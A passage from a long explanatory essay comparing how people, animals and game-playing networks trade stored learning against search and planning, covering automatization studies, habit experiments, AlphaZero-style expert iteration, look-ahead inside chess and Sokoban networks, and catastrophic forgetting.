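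What the model learns in context lasts only as long as a game, unless somebody saves its notes. The games also don't require many new concepts that build on each other, as linear algebra does. The results therefore don't refute Byrnes's claim about new sciences, but they do refute the broader idea that a frozen model can't learn an unfamiliar task by itself.

The scores are at best suggestive evidence of search. A model can't recall the rules of a game it has never seen, and it has to pursue a goal it has only just inferred, which is close to what Wentworth means by retargetable. But a player who can try moves freely and remember the results may need to plan only a move or two ahead. To tell planning from well-organized trial and error, researchers would have to count the wasted moves or look at what the model computes before each move.

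## What practice does to planning in people

If lifelong learning replaces search, people should plan less as they gain practice. Psychologists have studied this in tasks from simple sums to board games, and their results seem to conflict. Practised people recall answers they once had to work out, but in at least one game they also look further ahead than beginners.

### From counting to recall

Children first add by counting. To find 4 + 3, they count up three from four, which is slow but always works. After a few years, they know that the answer is seven. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that automatic skills in general develop this way. A novice begins with a general method. Each time she meets a problem, she stores a separate memory of it and her answer, which Logan calls an instance. When she meets the problem again, the method and the retrieval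 of each stored memory start at the same time, and her response comes from whichever finishes first.

In this theory people get faster even though neither the method nor any single memory does. Retrieval times vary at random, so the more memories there are, the sooner the fastest one arrives. Suppose counting takes 2 seconds, and each memory is equally likely to take any time between 1 and 4 seconds. The fastest of N memories then takes 1 + 3 / (N + 1) seconds on average. That is 2.5 seconds with one memory, which is slower than counting, but 1.5 seconds with five and 1.1 with 29. The gains are large at first and then shrink, a pattern that psychologists find in almost every skill and describe with the formula

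RT = a + bN⁻ᶜ

where RT is the time a task takes after N rounds of practice, a is the shortest possible time, b is the amount of time there is to save, and c is the rate of learning.

Logan tested the theory on adults with alphabet arithmetic, in which A + 2 = C is true because C comes two letters after A. Beginners count through the alphabet, and each extra step adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. The participants practised 80 such problems, all built on ten letters, until they had seen each one 72 times over 12 sessions. By then, adding five took hardly any longer than adding two, so they had apparently stopped counting. In a thirteenth session they got letters from the other half of the alphabet, and each step again added about 400 milliseconds.

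Nearly 6,000 trials had therefore done little to improve their counting. They had memorized the answers through practice, but their general method was much the same, and they could still use it for letters they hadn't practised. The experiment shows the same trade-off as the commuter example in the break-even calculation.

The shift to memory is better established than the details of the theory. In 1997 Timothy Rickard reported that people doing similar made-up arithmetic switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem, and that their learning was again highly specific to the problems they had practised. But the formula fitted their times only within each strategy, not across the switch, which he took as evidence against Logan's account. Other psychologists think that people never stop counting and only become too quick to notice it. The return to slow counting on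 new letters is hard to explain on this view, although people might have learned to count quickly only along the stretch of the alphabet they practised.

### Reusing part of an answer

Stored answers to whole problems are of limited use when problems rarely repeat exactly, but new problems often contain pieces of old ones. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people reuse these pieces. They told 146 people about an army whose enemy was trying to bribe its officers. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if his superior stays loyal. Participants saw which officers had defected and judged whether another officer had.

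Suppose both subordinates of a certain colonel have defected. The probability that the colonel has defected too is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

If there is no other information, the probability that the general above him has defected is

0.7 × 0.845 + 0.3 × 0.155 = 0.638

Someone who has already judged the colonel needs only the last step to judge the general. If she mistakenly put the colonel at 0.95, her error carries over and she will put the general at 0.68.

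The experiment's larger question also included information about another officer, but the principle was the same. Half of the participants got the smaller question first. Their answers to the larger one tended to follow from their earlier answers, with a correlation of 0.28 between predicted and actual answers. Participants who got the questions in the opposite order showed no such relationship. In a second experiment with quick yes-or-no answers, getting the smaller question first also made people faster on the larger one, relative to a similar question that gave them nothing to reuse.

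A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in people's answers, so much of that variation had other causes. *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2017) describes the trade-off in such reuse, which saves computation but introduces some bias.

This kind of reuse doesn't require lasting change, because the questions came within minutes of each other. A language model with frozen weights could also reuse an earlier answer still in its context. Logan's participants, by contrast, had to remember their answers from one session to the next.

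### Working for food that is no longer wanted

Stored responses also have a disadvantage when goals change. Animal researchers use a test called outcome devaluation, which comes close to measuring whether behaviour is retargetable in Wentworth's sense.

Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat as many as it likes or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Afterwards they return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. A moderately trained rat presses less than it would if it still wanted the pellets. Its behaviour depends on a connection between the lever and the pellets, and on what the pellets are now worth. After extensive training, the rat keeps pressing. Researchers call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second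 a habit.

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation of when the brain relies on planning and when it relies on habit. In their account, the brain estimates the value of each action in two ways. A planner searches through a learned model of what leads to what, and a habit system looks up a stored value built up from past rewards. The brain also tracks how uncertain each estimate is and acts on the more certain one.

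The planner makes better use of limited experience. If the rat learns that a passage leads to food, the planner can immediately use this in every plan that goes through the passage, whereas the habit system's stored values adjust only gradually as the rat repeats its actions. But searching many steps ahead requires approximations, which leave some error that practice doesn't remove. In an invented example, the variance of the habit system's estimate after n trials is 10/n, and the planner's is 2/n + 0.5. After one trial the planner is much more certain, with a variance of 2.5 against 10. The two are equal at n = 16, and after 100 trials the habit system is more certain, with 0.1 against 0.52.

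The model also explains the rat's mistake. Feeding the rat until it is full changes what the planner predicts, but the stored value of pressing the lever and the habit system's certainty both stay high until the rat experiences the result. Long practice can therefore give the habit system control even when the planner still works.

### Trying to give people habits

The same procedure works less reliably in people. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009), 31 people pressed keys for two snacks, each paired with its own pattern on a screen. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one snack until they wanted no more. In the final test, the three-day group kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than the one-day group did. Brain scans showed that activity in a region researchers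 associate with habit rose as training went on.

For years this was the only experiment to produce habits in people through extra training. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to do the same and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed a pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and checked whether students still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing than those who had practised twice.

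Two of the five experiments copied Tricomi's design as closely as possible. In the first, with 64 people, the one-day group made about 1,900 key presses in training and the three-day group about 8,600. In the second, with 51 people, the figures were about 2,100 and 11,400. Both groups in both experiments pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, and the extra training made no detectable difference. The data were nearly four times as likely if training length had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence of no effect. The second experiment added a test that gave people only 800 milliseconds to respond. Out of 27 chances for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. The three-day group reported pressing with less conscious effort, so the action may have become more automatic while still depending on whether people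 wanted the snack.

The replications were not exact. Their participants heard every day that they needn't press for a snack they didn't want, while Tricomi's heard this only on the first day. De Wit and colleagues suspect that the difference matters little, but a daily reminder of the goal might keep people thinking about it.

In 2023, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reported inducing habits with a game that people played on their own phones. Longer training made players less sensitive to changes in the value of the rewards. But the most engaged players, who had practiced and won the most, were more likely to stay goal-directed. Practice alone therefore doesn't predict who forms a habit. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) had linked a tendency to plan with resistance to habits, but the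 phone study found no such link.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't devalue the reward enough. For example, someone who could still eat a few more chocolates has a good reason to press the key that delivers them.

Habits may be hard to produce in these experiments because most of the ones with people use two rewards. Daw, Niv and Dayan's model predicts that animals stay goal-directed for longer when they work for two different rewards by two different actions. Three days is also short compared with a year of commuting. On the available evidence, healthy people keep their ability to change goals through thousands of repetitions of a simple action. However, passing the devaluation test takes very little search, since a person only has to remember which key goes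 with which snack and whether she wants that snack.

### Looking further ahead with practice

A board game requires more planning than a snack experiment. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a version of tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-9 board, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so hardly anyone could get far by memorizing whole positions.

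To estimate how far ahead people looked, the researchers built a computer model of a player and fitted it to each person's moves. The model judges a position s at a glance by the formula

V(s) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s)

where fᵢ(s) counts how often a pattern, such as three pieces in a row, appears on the board, and the weight wᵢ is what the pattern is worth. It then searches, following the most promising sequence of moves first and dropping moves that look bad. To make its mistakes resemble those of people, it sometimes overlooks a pattern, and its judgements include some random error.

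The evidence that people do something like this is fairly good. The model exactly predicted 41% of the moves made by 40 players, and versions without search did worse. In a separate experiment, the squares that ten players looked at correlated with the squares that the model's search visited, at 0.54. People familiar with the game were right only 55% of the time when they tried to tell the model's play from a person's.

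Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their planning depth, meaning the length of the best line of play in the fitted model's search, rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. They also overlooked fewer patterns. They moved faster in later sessions, so the deeper planning didn't come from taking longer. Their overall strength rose by 90 Elo points, the unit used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The weights that players gave to patterns did not improve, and this lowered their strength by about 7 points.

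The researchers found the same increase in 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app. Their planning depth rose by a little under one move between their first 20 games and games 81 to 100. The app users initially judged patterns less well than the laboratory players, but their judgement did improve with practice.

The absolute figures may be too high. The model's estimates of planning depth, four to six moves counting both players' turns, are higher than players themselves report. The researchers think that people plan the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely, and a more realistic rule for when to stop searching gave lower figures. Planning depth still increased with practice under a range of such rules.

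Strong players may also look further ahead because they have learned that it helps. In a puzzle about collecting gems, *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that people planned about as deeply as each problem required, from one step to eight. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people new to a game reason about it with quick, shallow simulations, which fits the idea that deep planning comes with experience.

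### How better recognition deepens search

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether experts do better because they recognize patterns or because they search further. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the four-in-a-row study in that debate. In the study, players reconstructed boards from memory, and strong players were better at remembering the patterns that matter in the game. The two explanations are compatible, because a player who sees those patterns faster can judge more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

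Recognition can also shorten the list of moves worth considering. If a player has b options at each move and can examine B positions, she can look d moves ahead, where

bᵈ = B, so d = log B / log b

With a million positions and ten options per move, d is 6, because 10⁶ is a million. If better judgement lets her dismiss six of the ten options at a glance, four remain, and d is about 10, because 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. She examines about the same number of positions and sees four moves further. (The calculation counts only the positions at the end of each line, but including those along the way changes little.)

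Speed helps much less. If she examines positions twice as fast but still considers all ten options, her depth rises from 6 to 6.3. People examine far fewer than a million positions, but the same formula applies. With 100 positions, cutting ten options to four raises the depth from 2 to 3.3.

This calculation shows how stored knowledge and search can grow together, but it doesn't measure what happened in the four-in-a-row study. The laboratory players planned deeper without getting better at valuing patterns, which fits faster recognition better than considering fewer moves. The app users improved at both. Dismissing moves is also risky. If a player wrongly discards her best move 5% of the time, a plan that includes five of her own moves has only a 77% chance of keeping the best move each time.

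Practice seems to replace search when whole problems repeat, and to deepen it when only patterns within them do. In alphabet arithmetic, the same problems came back 72 times, and people memorized the answers. In four-in-a-row, whole positions rarely came back, but people learned the patterns that did and used them to search. Most work is a mixture of the two. Benito had never housed 13 people at two days' notice, but he had probably booked rooms and judged how long errands take, which would have left him fewer options to consider.

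### What a learner without lasting change would lose

A four-in-a-row player who kept nothing from one session to the next could still search, but she would begin the fifth session as she began the first, planning about one move less deeply than if she had retained what she learned, and overlooking more. In the calculation, she would still have ten options per move, so looking ten moves ahead would mean examining 10 billion positions, about 10,000 times as many as for a player who has learned to narrow the choice to four.

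Notes could make up some of this loss. An 80-line table would cover all the problems Logan's participants practised, and a frozen language model could read it in its prompt. A note can also list which patterns matter in four-in-a-row. But the players in the experiment improved mainly by noticing patterns more quickly and reliably, and a beginner with a list of patterns still has to find them on the board. Experiments on people can't show how well such a list would work for a language model.

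A frozen network trained on millions of chess games can narrow down which moves to consider from its first move after release. It is in a beginner's position only with games its training didn't cover, such as one invented after the training ended.

A deployed network with frozen weights would not form new habits, because answering the same request repeatedly doesn't strengthen that response in its weights. It can therefore switch to a new goal in the prompt as easily the thousandth time as the first. But training may have left it with habits, and it can't unlearn them through use the way a driver unlearns a route after a few wasted trips to a closed bridge.

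## How game-playing programs trade training against search

When a person plays a good move, researchers can only estimate how much of it she recognized and how much she worked out. With a game-playing program, they can measure the two separately by turning off the search, letting the program play the move its trained network rates highest, and comparing the results with those of the full program.

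### Turning search into stored judgement

In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from its rules and from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with two parts. The first is a network with weights θ, which takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s; θ)

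Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates how likely the current player is to win. Both outputs reflect what the program learned in training.

The second part is a tree search, which programmers wrote by hand. It tries out continuations from the current position, one line of play at a time. At each point in a line it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

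Q is the average evaluation of earlier lines through that move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves the network gave the highest probability and drops those whose evaluations stay low. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates Q for each move in the line. During training, the program took about 0.4 seconds to explore 1,600 lines before each move.

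Training then makes the network's outputs more like the results of the search. For each position in the finished games, the loop adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and πₐ is the share of the search's attention that went to move a.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search tries them 300, 1,200 and 100 times, or 19%, 75% and 6% of the total. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these shares, so in similar positions it will come to give B the highest probability before any search. The next search can then start from B and use its 1,600 tries to look for something better. AlphaGo Zero repeated this over 4.9 million games in three days, and a larger version played 29 million games in 40 days.

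Expert iteration is amortization repeated many times. A slow search acts as the expert, and a fast network learns to imitate it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that applies this method to chess and shogi. DeepMind later adapted the method to mathematical proofs in AlphaProof.

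### What search adds after training

After training, AlphaGo Zero plays with frozen weights, but search still makes it much stronger. With five seconds per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing the most probable move each time, was rated 3,055. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. By the same formula, this 2,130-point gap means the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

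The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. Training had given it about as much skill as the older program got from its networks and search combined, but search was still useful.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess network that follows instructions about playing style, includes a recent case, ChessLFM. The ratings come from different tests, so only ratings in the same row can be compared.

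| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 |

How much a program gains from search depends on how much searching it does and on which network output it uses to choose moves without a tree search. For AlphaZero and Leela, the table uses the network's move probabilities. When the programs instead chose moves by the network's estimate of who would win, they reached ratings of 1,992 and 2,418 without a tree search, so the search added less.

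The same pattern holds outside chess and Go. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), researchers have used both training and search to improve play in games with hidden information, including Diplomacy, where players negotiate in ordinary language. The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and 3,444 for Leela.

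Good stored judgement also makes search more efficient. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and the 2016 version of Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Its network directed the search to promising moves. A practised player gains the same advantage by dismissing most of her options at a glance.

### How much search training can replace

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search training can replace. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He then varied how much search the trained networks did. On a 9 by 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation per move. For a network of the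 same size, this would reduce a search of 64 positions to about four. Training can replace search only until the search is down to a single position.

Multiplying training by some factor lets a program divide its search by some factor, so the amounts of computation exchanged need not be equal. Suppose training takes a million units and each move takes 15. Ten times the training takes another nine million units and reduces each move to one unit. At 14 units saved per move, the savings match the extra training after about 643,000 moves, or about 16,000 games of 40 moves each. A network with millions of users could play that many games in a day, but few people play that many serious games in their lives.

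Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because he had thought that improving play took much less computation through search than through training. He explained that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same assumption in their model of when training produces search.

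The figure of 15 comes from one small game, which Jones's best programs played almost perfectly after about three hours of training on a single graphics card. There is no reason to expect the same rate in chess, let alone in office work. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similarly regular gains in Connect Four and Pentago, but only from training. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found limited evidence of such a law for trading training against search in language models, because the necessary experiments are expensive. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) still refers to game-playing programs when it discusses the trade-off.

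### Chess without a search program

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a search program's skill a network can store. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning for 15.3 billion combinations of a position and a move, which would have taken about 24 years if done one at a time. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. The resulting chess program uses the network to rate every legal move and plays the one rated highest.

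The largest network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it generalized well beyond what it could have memorized. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that produced its training data reached 2,713. The researchers suggest that the network's two ratings differ because people resign in lost positions where programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses the word "master" for such results, on the grounds that "grandmaster" is too strong.

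The network also had trouble finishing games. In a winning position, it might give several moves a nearly 100% chance of winning. Because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could switch back and forth between two ways to win until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked certain to win. The program therefore relied on a little search in positions where it mattered that successive moves followed the same plan.

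Newer networks have improved on these results. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a 191-million-weight network that plays without search and that also strengthened the full Leela program when the developers added search. In *CHSM8*, search gave ChessLFM its extra 314 points but made each move take about 30 times as long. Two of the paper's own networks beat ChessLFM with search in direct games while using a single pass per move, although they rated lower against Stockfish. Better training can thus improve play more than adding search to a weaker network does, but the best results still come from combining search with a strong network.

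### Looking ahead inside the network

A network might still search without a search program, because it might have learned to look ahead in its activations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

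If the network chooses the knight move because of the later rook move, then its activations for h4 should matter. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that affected which move was best. They ran the network on the changed position, then copied its activations for one square into the network while it processed the original. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square of the third move (h4 in the example), the average effect was enough to reduce a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%. Apart from the square of the first move and the one they had changed, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

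They also found an attention connection that often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection, a single number, to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from activations, to identify the square of the third move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

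These experiments are good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles because they were likely to require it, and followed only one line of play in each. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers alternatives and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead, so it may find the right line internally but not play it.

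Leela's developers had trained this network on the results of tree searches by an earlier version. It seems to have stored part of a procedure for looking ahead, as well as the answers the searches produced. The network has no loops, yet it can look several moves ahead within its 15 layers. This also bears on Vendrov's objection that training favours search only in networks with loops.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of planning. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had loops and ran three rounds of computation before each move. Like Wang's network, it learned by model-free reinforcement learning.

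The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes abandoned one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves at the start, the network used the 15 extra rounds of computation to improve its plan.

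They then changed the plan by adding the probes' patterns to the network's activations. In levels built with a short route and a long one, the added patterns marked the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the way to go. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In levels where the choice concerned a box's route, the intervention succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar size succeeded much less often, in 28% to 34% of cases for the player's route and 4% to 32% for the box's. The internal plans therefore helped to determine the moves, whereas in the two-step task a small table of responses could have produced the same behaviour.

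Training produced this planner, so it is a counterexample to the idea that planning has to be part of a system's original design, as Byrnes thinks it is in the brain. The design did help, because the network's loops and grid-shaped memory suit Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also found that the network could plan in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared during play. But its goal was always to get the boxes onto the targets, so the experiment doesn't show general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense.

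### Learning a position and then forgetting it

An older Go program shows that search can itself be a form of learning. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, introduced Dyna-2, which has two sets of weights. In their Go experiments, the permanent weights θ came from 100,000 practice games and stayed fixed during play. The temporary weights θ̄ started at zero in each new game. Before every move, the program simulated games from the current position and updated the temporary weights with the same kind of rule that had trained the permanent ones. It valued a move by adding the two together:

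Q̄(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ + φ(s, a) · θ̄

Here φ records which of nearly a million small patterns of stones the move would leave on the board. (The Go program also converted the sum into a probability of winning.)

Go players consider a shape called the empty triangle bad, but in some positions it is the right move. Suppose a program's permanent weights give the shape a value of −0.3. If the shape does well in games simulated from the current position, the temporary weights might add 0.5, for a total of 0.2. The program discards this correction after the game, so the shape's permanent value stays at −0.3.

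With only the permanent weights, the program won just 5% of its games against GnuGo, a standard opponent. With only the temporary weights, it did slightly better than a leading search method of the time, and it did best with both sets.

Dyna-2 is a modest, working version of Wentworth's full re-optimization, and it amounts to a search for the current move. A frozen transformer has to compute any similar correction with whatever method it learned in training, and keep the result in its activations.

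### From board games to people

Board games make search unusually easy. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) points out that a program can have a perfect model of chess or Go, while in other settings it has to learn a model first. AlphaZero could compute exactly which position a move would lead to, but Benito could not predict a landlord's reply with the same certainty. If each step of a prediction is 90% reliable, a plan that depends on five steps has a 59% chance of going as expected. People therefore have less to gain than a chess program from searching far ahead, and more to gain from trying something and learning from the result.

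The goal of a board game is also fixed. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the network's estimate v always meant the expected result under that game's rules. If the goal changed to losing, rescoring finished games wouldn't be enough, because most lines in the search stop before the game ends, and the network would still rate those positions by the old goal. A chess teacher, by contrast, can decide to let a child win without years of retraining. Wentworth argued that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, but AlphaZero's value estimate depends heavily on both.

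People and programs also differ in what they keep from a search. A player who spends 20 minutes finding a strong reply may remember it at her next tournament. Once its weights were frozen, AlphaZero would have to find the reply again, because only the training loop stored the results of its searches. During training, though, AlphaZero learned continually and searched before every move. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* notes that in board-game experiments, more search improved play at every stage of training that researchers tested. This supports Hubinger's view that a system can keep learning and still benefit from search, although AlphaZero's programmers had supplied its search.

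## Forgetting in brains and in networks

A neural network that kept storing what it worked out, as people do, would have to fit each new answer into weights that already hold many others, which tends to damage the earlier ones. If the damage is serious, storing an answer has a drawback beyond the computation needed to learn it, and working the answer out again becomes more attractive.

### Why a network forgets

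A simple example is a network that multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero. The network first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 1. Training raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The network then learns that (1, 0) should give 0. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training lowers it to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5. The network now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but its answer for (1, 1) has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

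The old example had no influence on the second round of training, which used only the error on the new one. In general, one training step on a new input x′ with the right answer y′ changes the network's answer to an old input x by

η (y′ − w·x′)(x′·x)

where η is the size of the step, the first bracket is the error on the new input, and x′·x measures how much the two inputs overlap. Here the error is −0.5 and the overlap is 1, so with η = 1 the old answer falls by 0.5. If the new input had been (1, −1), the overlap would have been 1 − 1 = 0, and the network could have learned any answer to it without disturbing the first. Overlap is also useful, because it lets practice on one input improve the answers to similar ones.

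These two weights can produce both correct answers, because (0, 1) gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. Alternating between the examples moves the weights toward those values. Correcting the first answer again changes them to (0.25, 0.75), and correcting the second changes them to (0, 0.75). The first answer is now 0.75. After another round it is 0.875, and it continues to approach 1. Researchers use the term "replay" for mixing old examples with new ones in this way.

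Replay can't help if no single set of weights gives all the correct answers. Suppose the network must also learn that (0, 1) gives 0.5. The second weight would have to be 1 for the first two answers and 0.5 for the third, so at least one answer will be wrong.

### Two learning systems in the brain

Learning a new colleague's name doesn't usually make a person forget other colleagues' names. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids such forgetting by learning at different speeds in two places. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. According to Transformer, it uses sets of neurons that overlap relatively little, which limits the damage to other memories. The neocortex learns slowly and lets related memories share neurons,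 so it can pick up what they have in common. The hippocampus later replays recent experiences, and the neocortex learns them gradually, mixed with other experiences.

McClelland and his colleagues demonstrated the problem on a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, for example that robins fly and salmon swim. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. The network learned quickly when it trained on the penguin alone, but it lost some of what it had learned about other animals. It learned more slowly and lost very little when the researchers mixed the penguin in with the earlier examples.

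Later work has changed the theory in several ways, including its account of how slowly the neocortex learns. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats for weeks to find different flavours of food in an arena. The rats then learned the locations of two new flavours in a single trial, and they still remembered them after the researchers damaged the hippocampus two days later. McClelland found that his network, too, could quickly learn about a new animal that resembled the ones it knew. The penguin was harder to learn because it contradicted what the network had learned about birds. In a 2016 revision with Dharshan Kumaran and Demis Hassabis, he added that the hippocampus may replay surprising or rewarding experiences more often than ordinary ones, so the neocortex needn't learn from a representative sample of experience.

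The division between fast and slow may also be less sharp than the theory suggested. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's essay, points out that synapses can change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime, and that memory for events works over periods from under a minute to many years. The boundary between a language model's context and its weights is much sharper.

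On the revised account, new information is harder to store when it fits poorly with what is already stored. An office clerk can easily fit a client's new name into what they already know, but a new law that reverses an old rule conflicts with it, much as a penguin conflicts with the knowledge that birds fly.

### One task at a time

Networks need replay because they learn badly from one task at a time, but people sometimes learn better that way. In *Comparing Continual Task Learning in Minds and Machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues asked people to decide which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. In one garden the answer depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Some people practised one garden for a long stretch and then the other, while others switched between them at random. Those who had practised in long blocks did better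 on a final test that mixed the gardens. Standard networks, by contrast, learned both gardens from mixed practice but forgot the first one after practising in blocks.

People also benefit from blocked training when they learn from stories. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories one sentence at a time and guessed what would happen next. Stories that began in the Jungle Brew House followed one pattern of events and stories that began in the Deep Ocean Cafe followed another, but nobody told the readers this. In simulations, a model that kept all the stories in a single body of knowledge suffered interference when the two kinds came in blocks, but did almost perfectly when they were mixed. Models could avoid this interference only if they were able to split their knowledge in two.

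*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a network that behaves more like the people in the garden experiment. A learned gate ties the cue for each task to the units that task needs, so practice on the second task leaves the first task's units mostly unchanged. The cue also fades gradually when the task changes, so with mixed practice some of the last task's cue is still present on the next trial, which makes the two tasks hard to tell apart. The gate's effect suggests that people avoid some forgetting by recognizing that they are in a new situation, before any replay takes place.

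### When people forget like networks

However, people don't always keep two tasks apart. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave 305 people and 305 small networks the same training. The learners had to place six plants on a ring, first at their summer locations and then at their winter ones. In the first task, for example, every plant's winter location might be 120 degrees clockwise from its summer one. After 120 trials, the learners were given six new plants. The rule for these plants was the same as before for one group, differed by 30 degrees for a second and differed by 180 degrees for a third. After another 120 trials, the learners went back to the first six plants.

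People and networks both started the second task better when its rule was similar to the first, but both later did worse when they went back to the first rule. After learning a rule that differed by 30 degrees, the networks applied it to the old plants too and completely lost the first rule. They returned to the first rule without difficulty after learning the opposite one. The networks used the same activity patterns for similar rules, so changing one rule changed the other, but they used separate patterns for the opposite rule.

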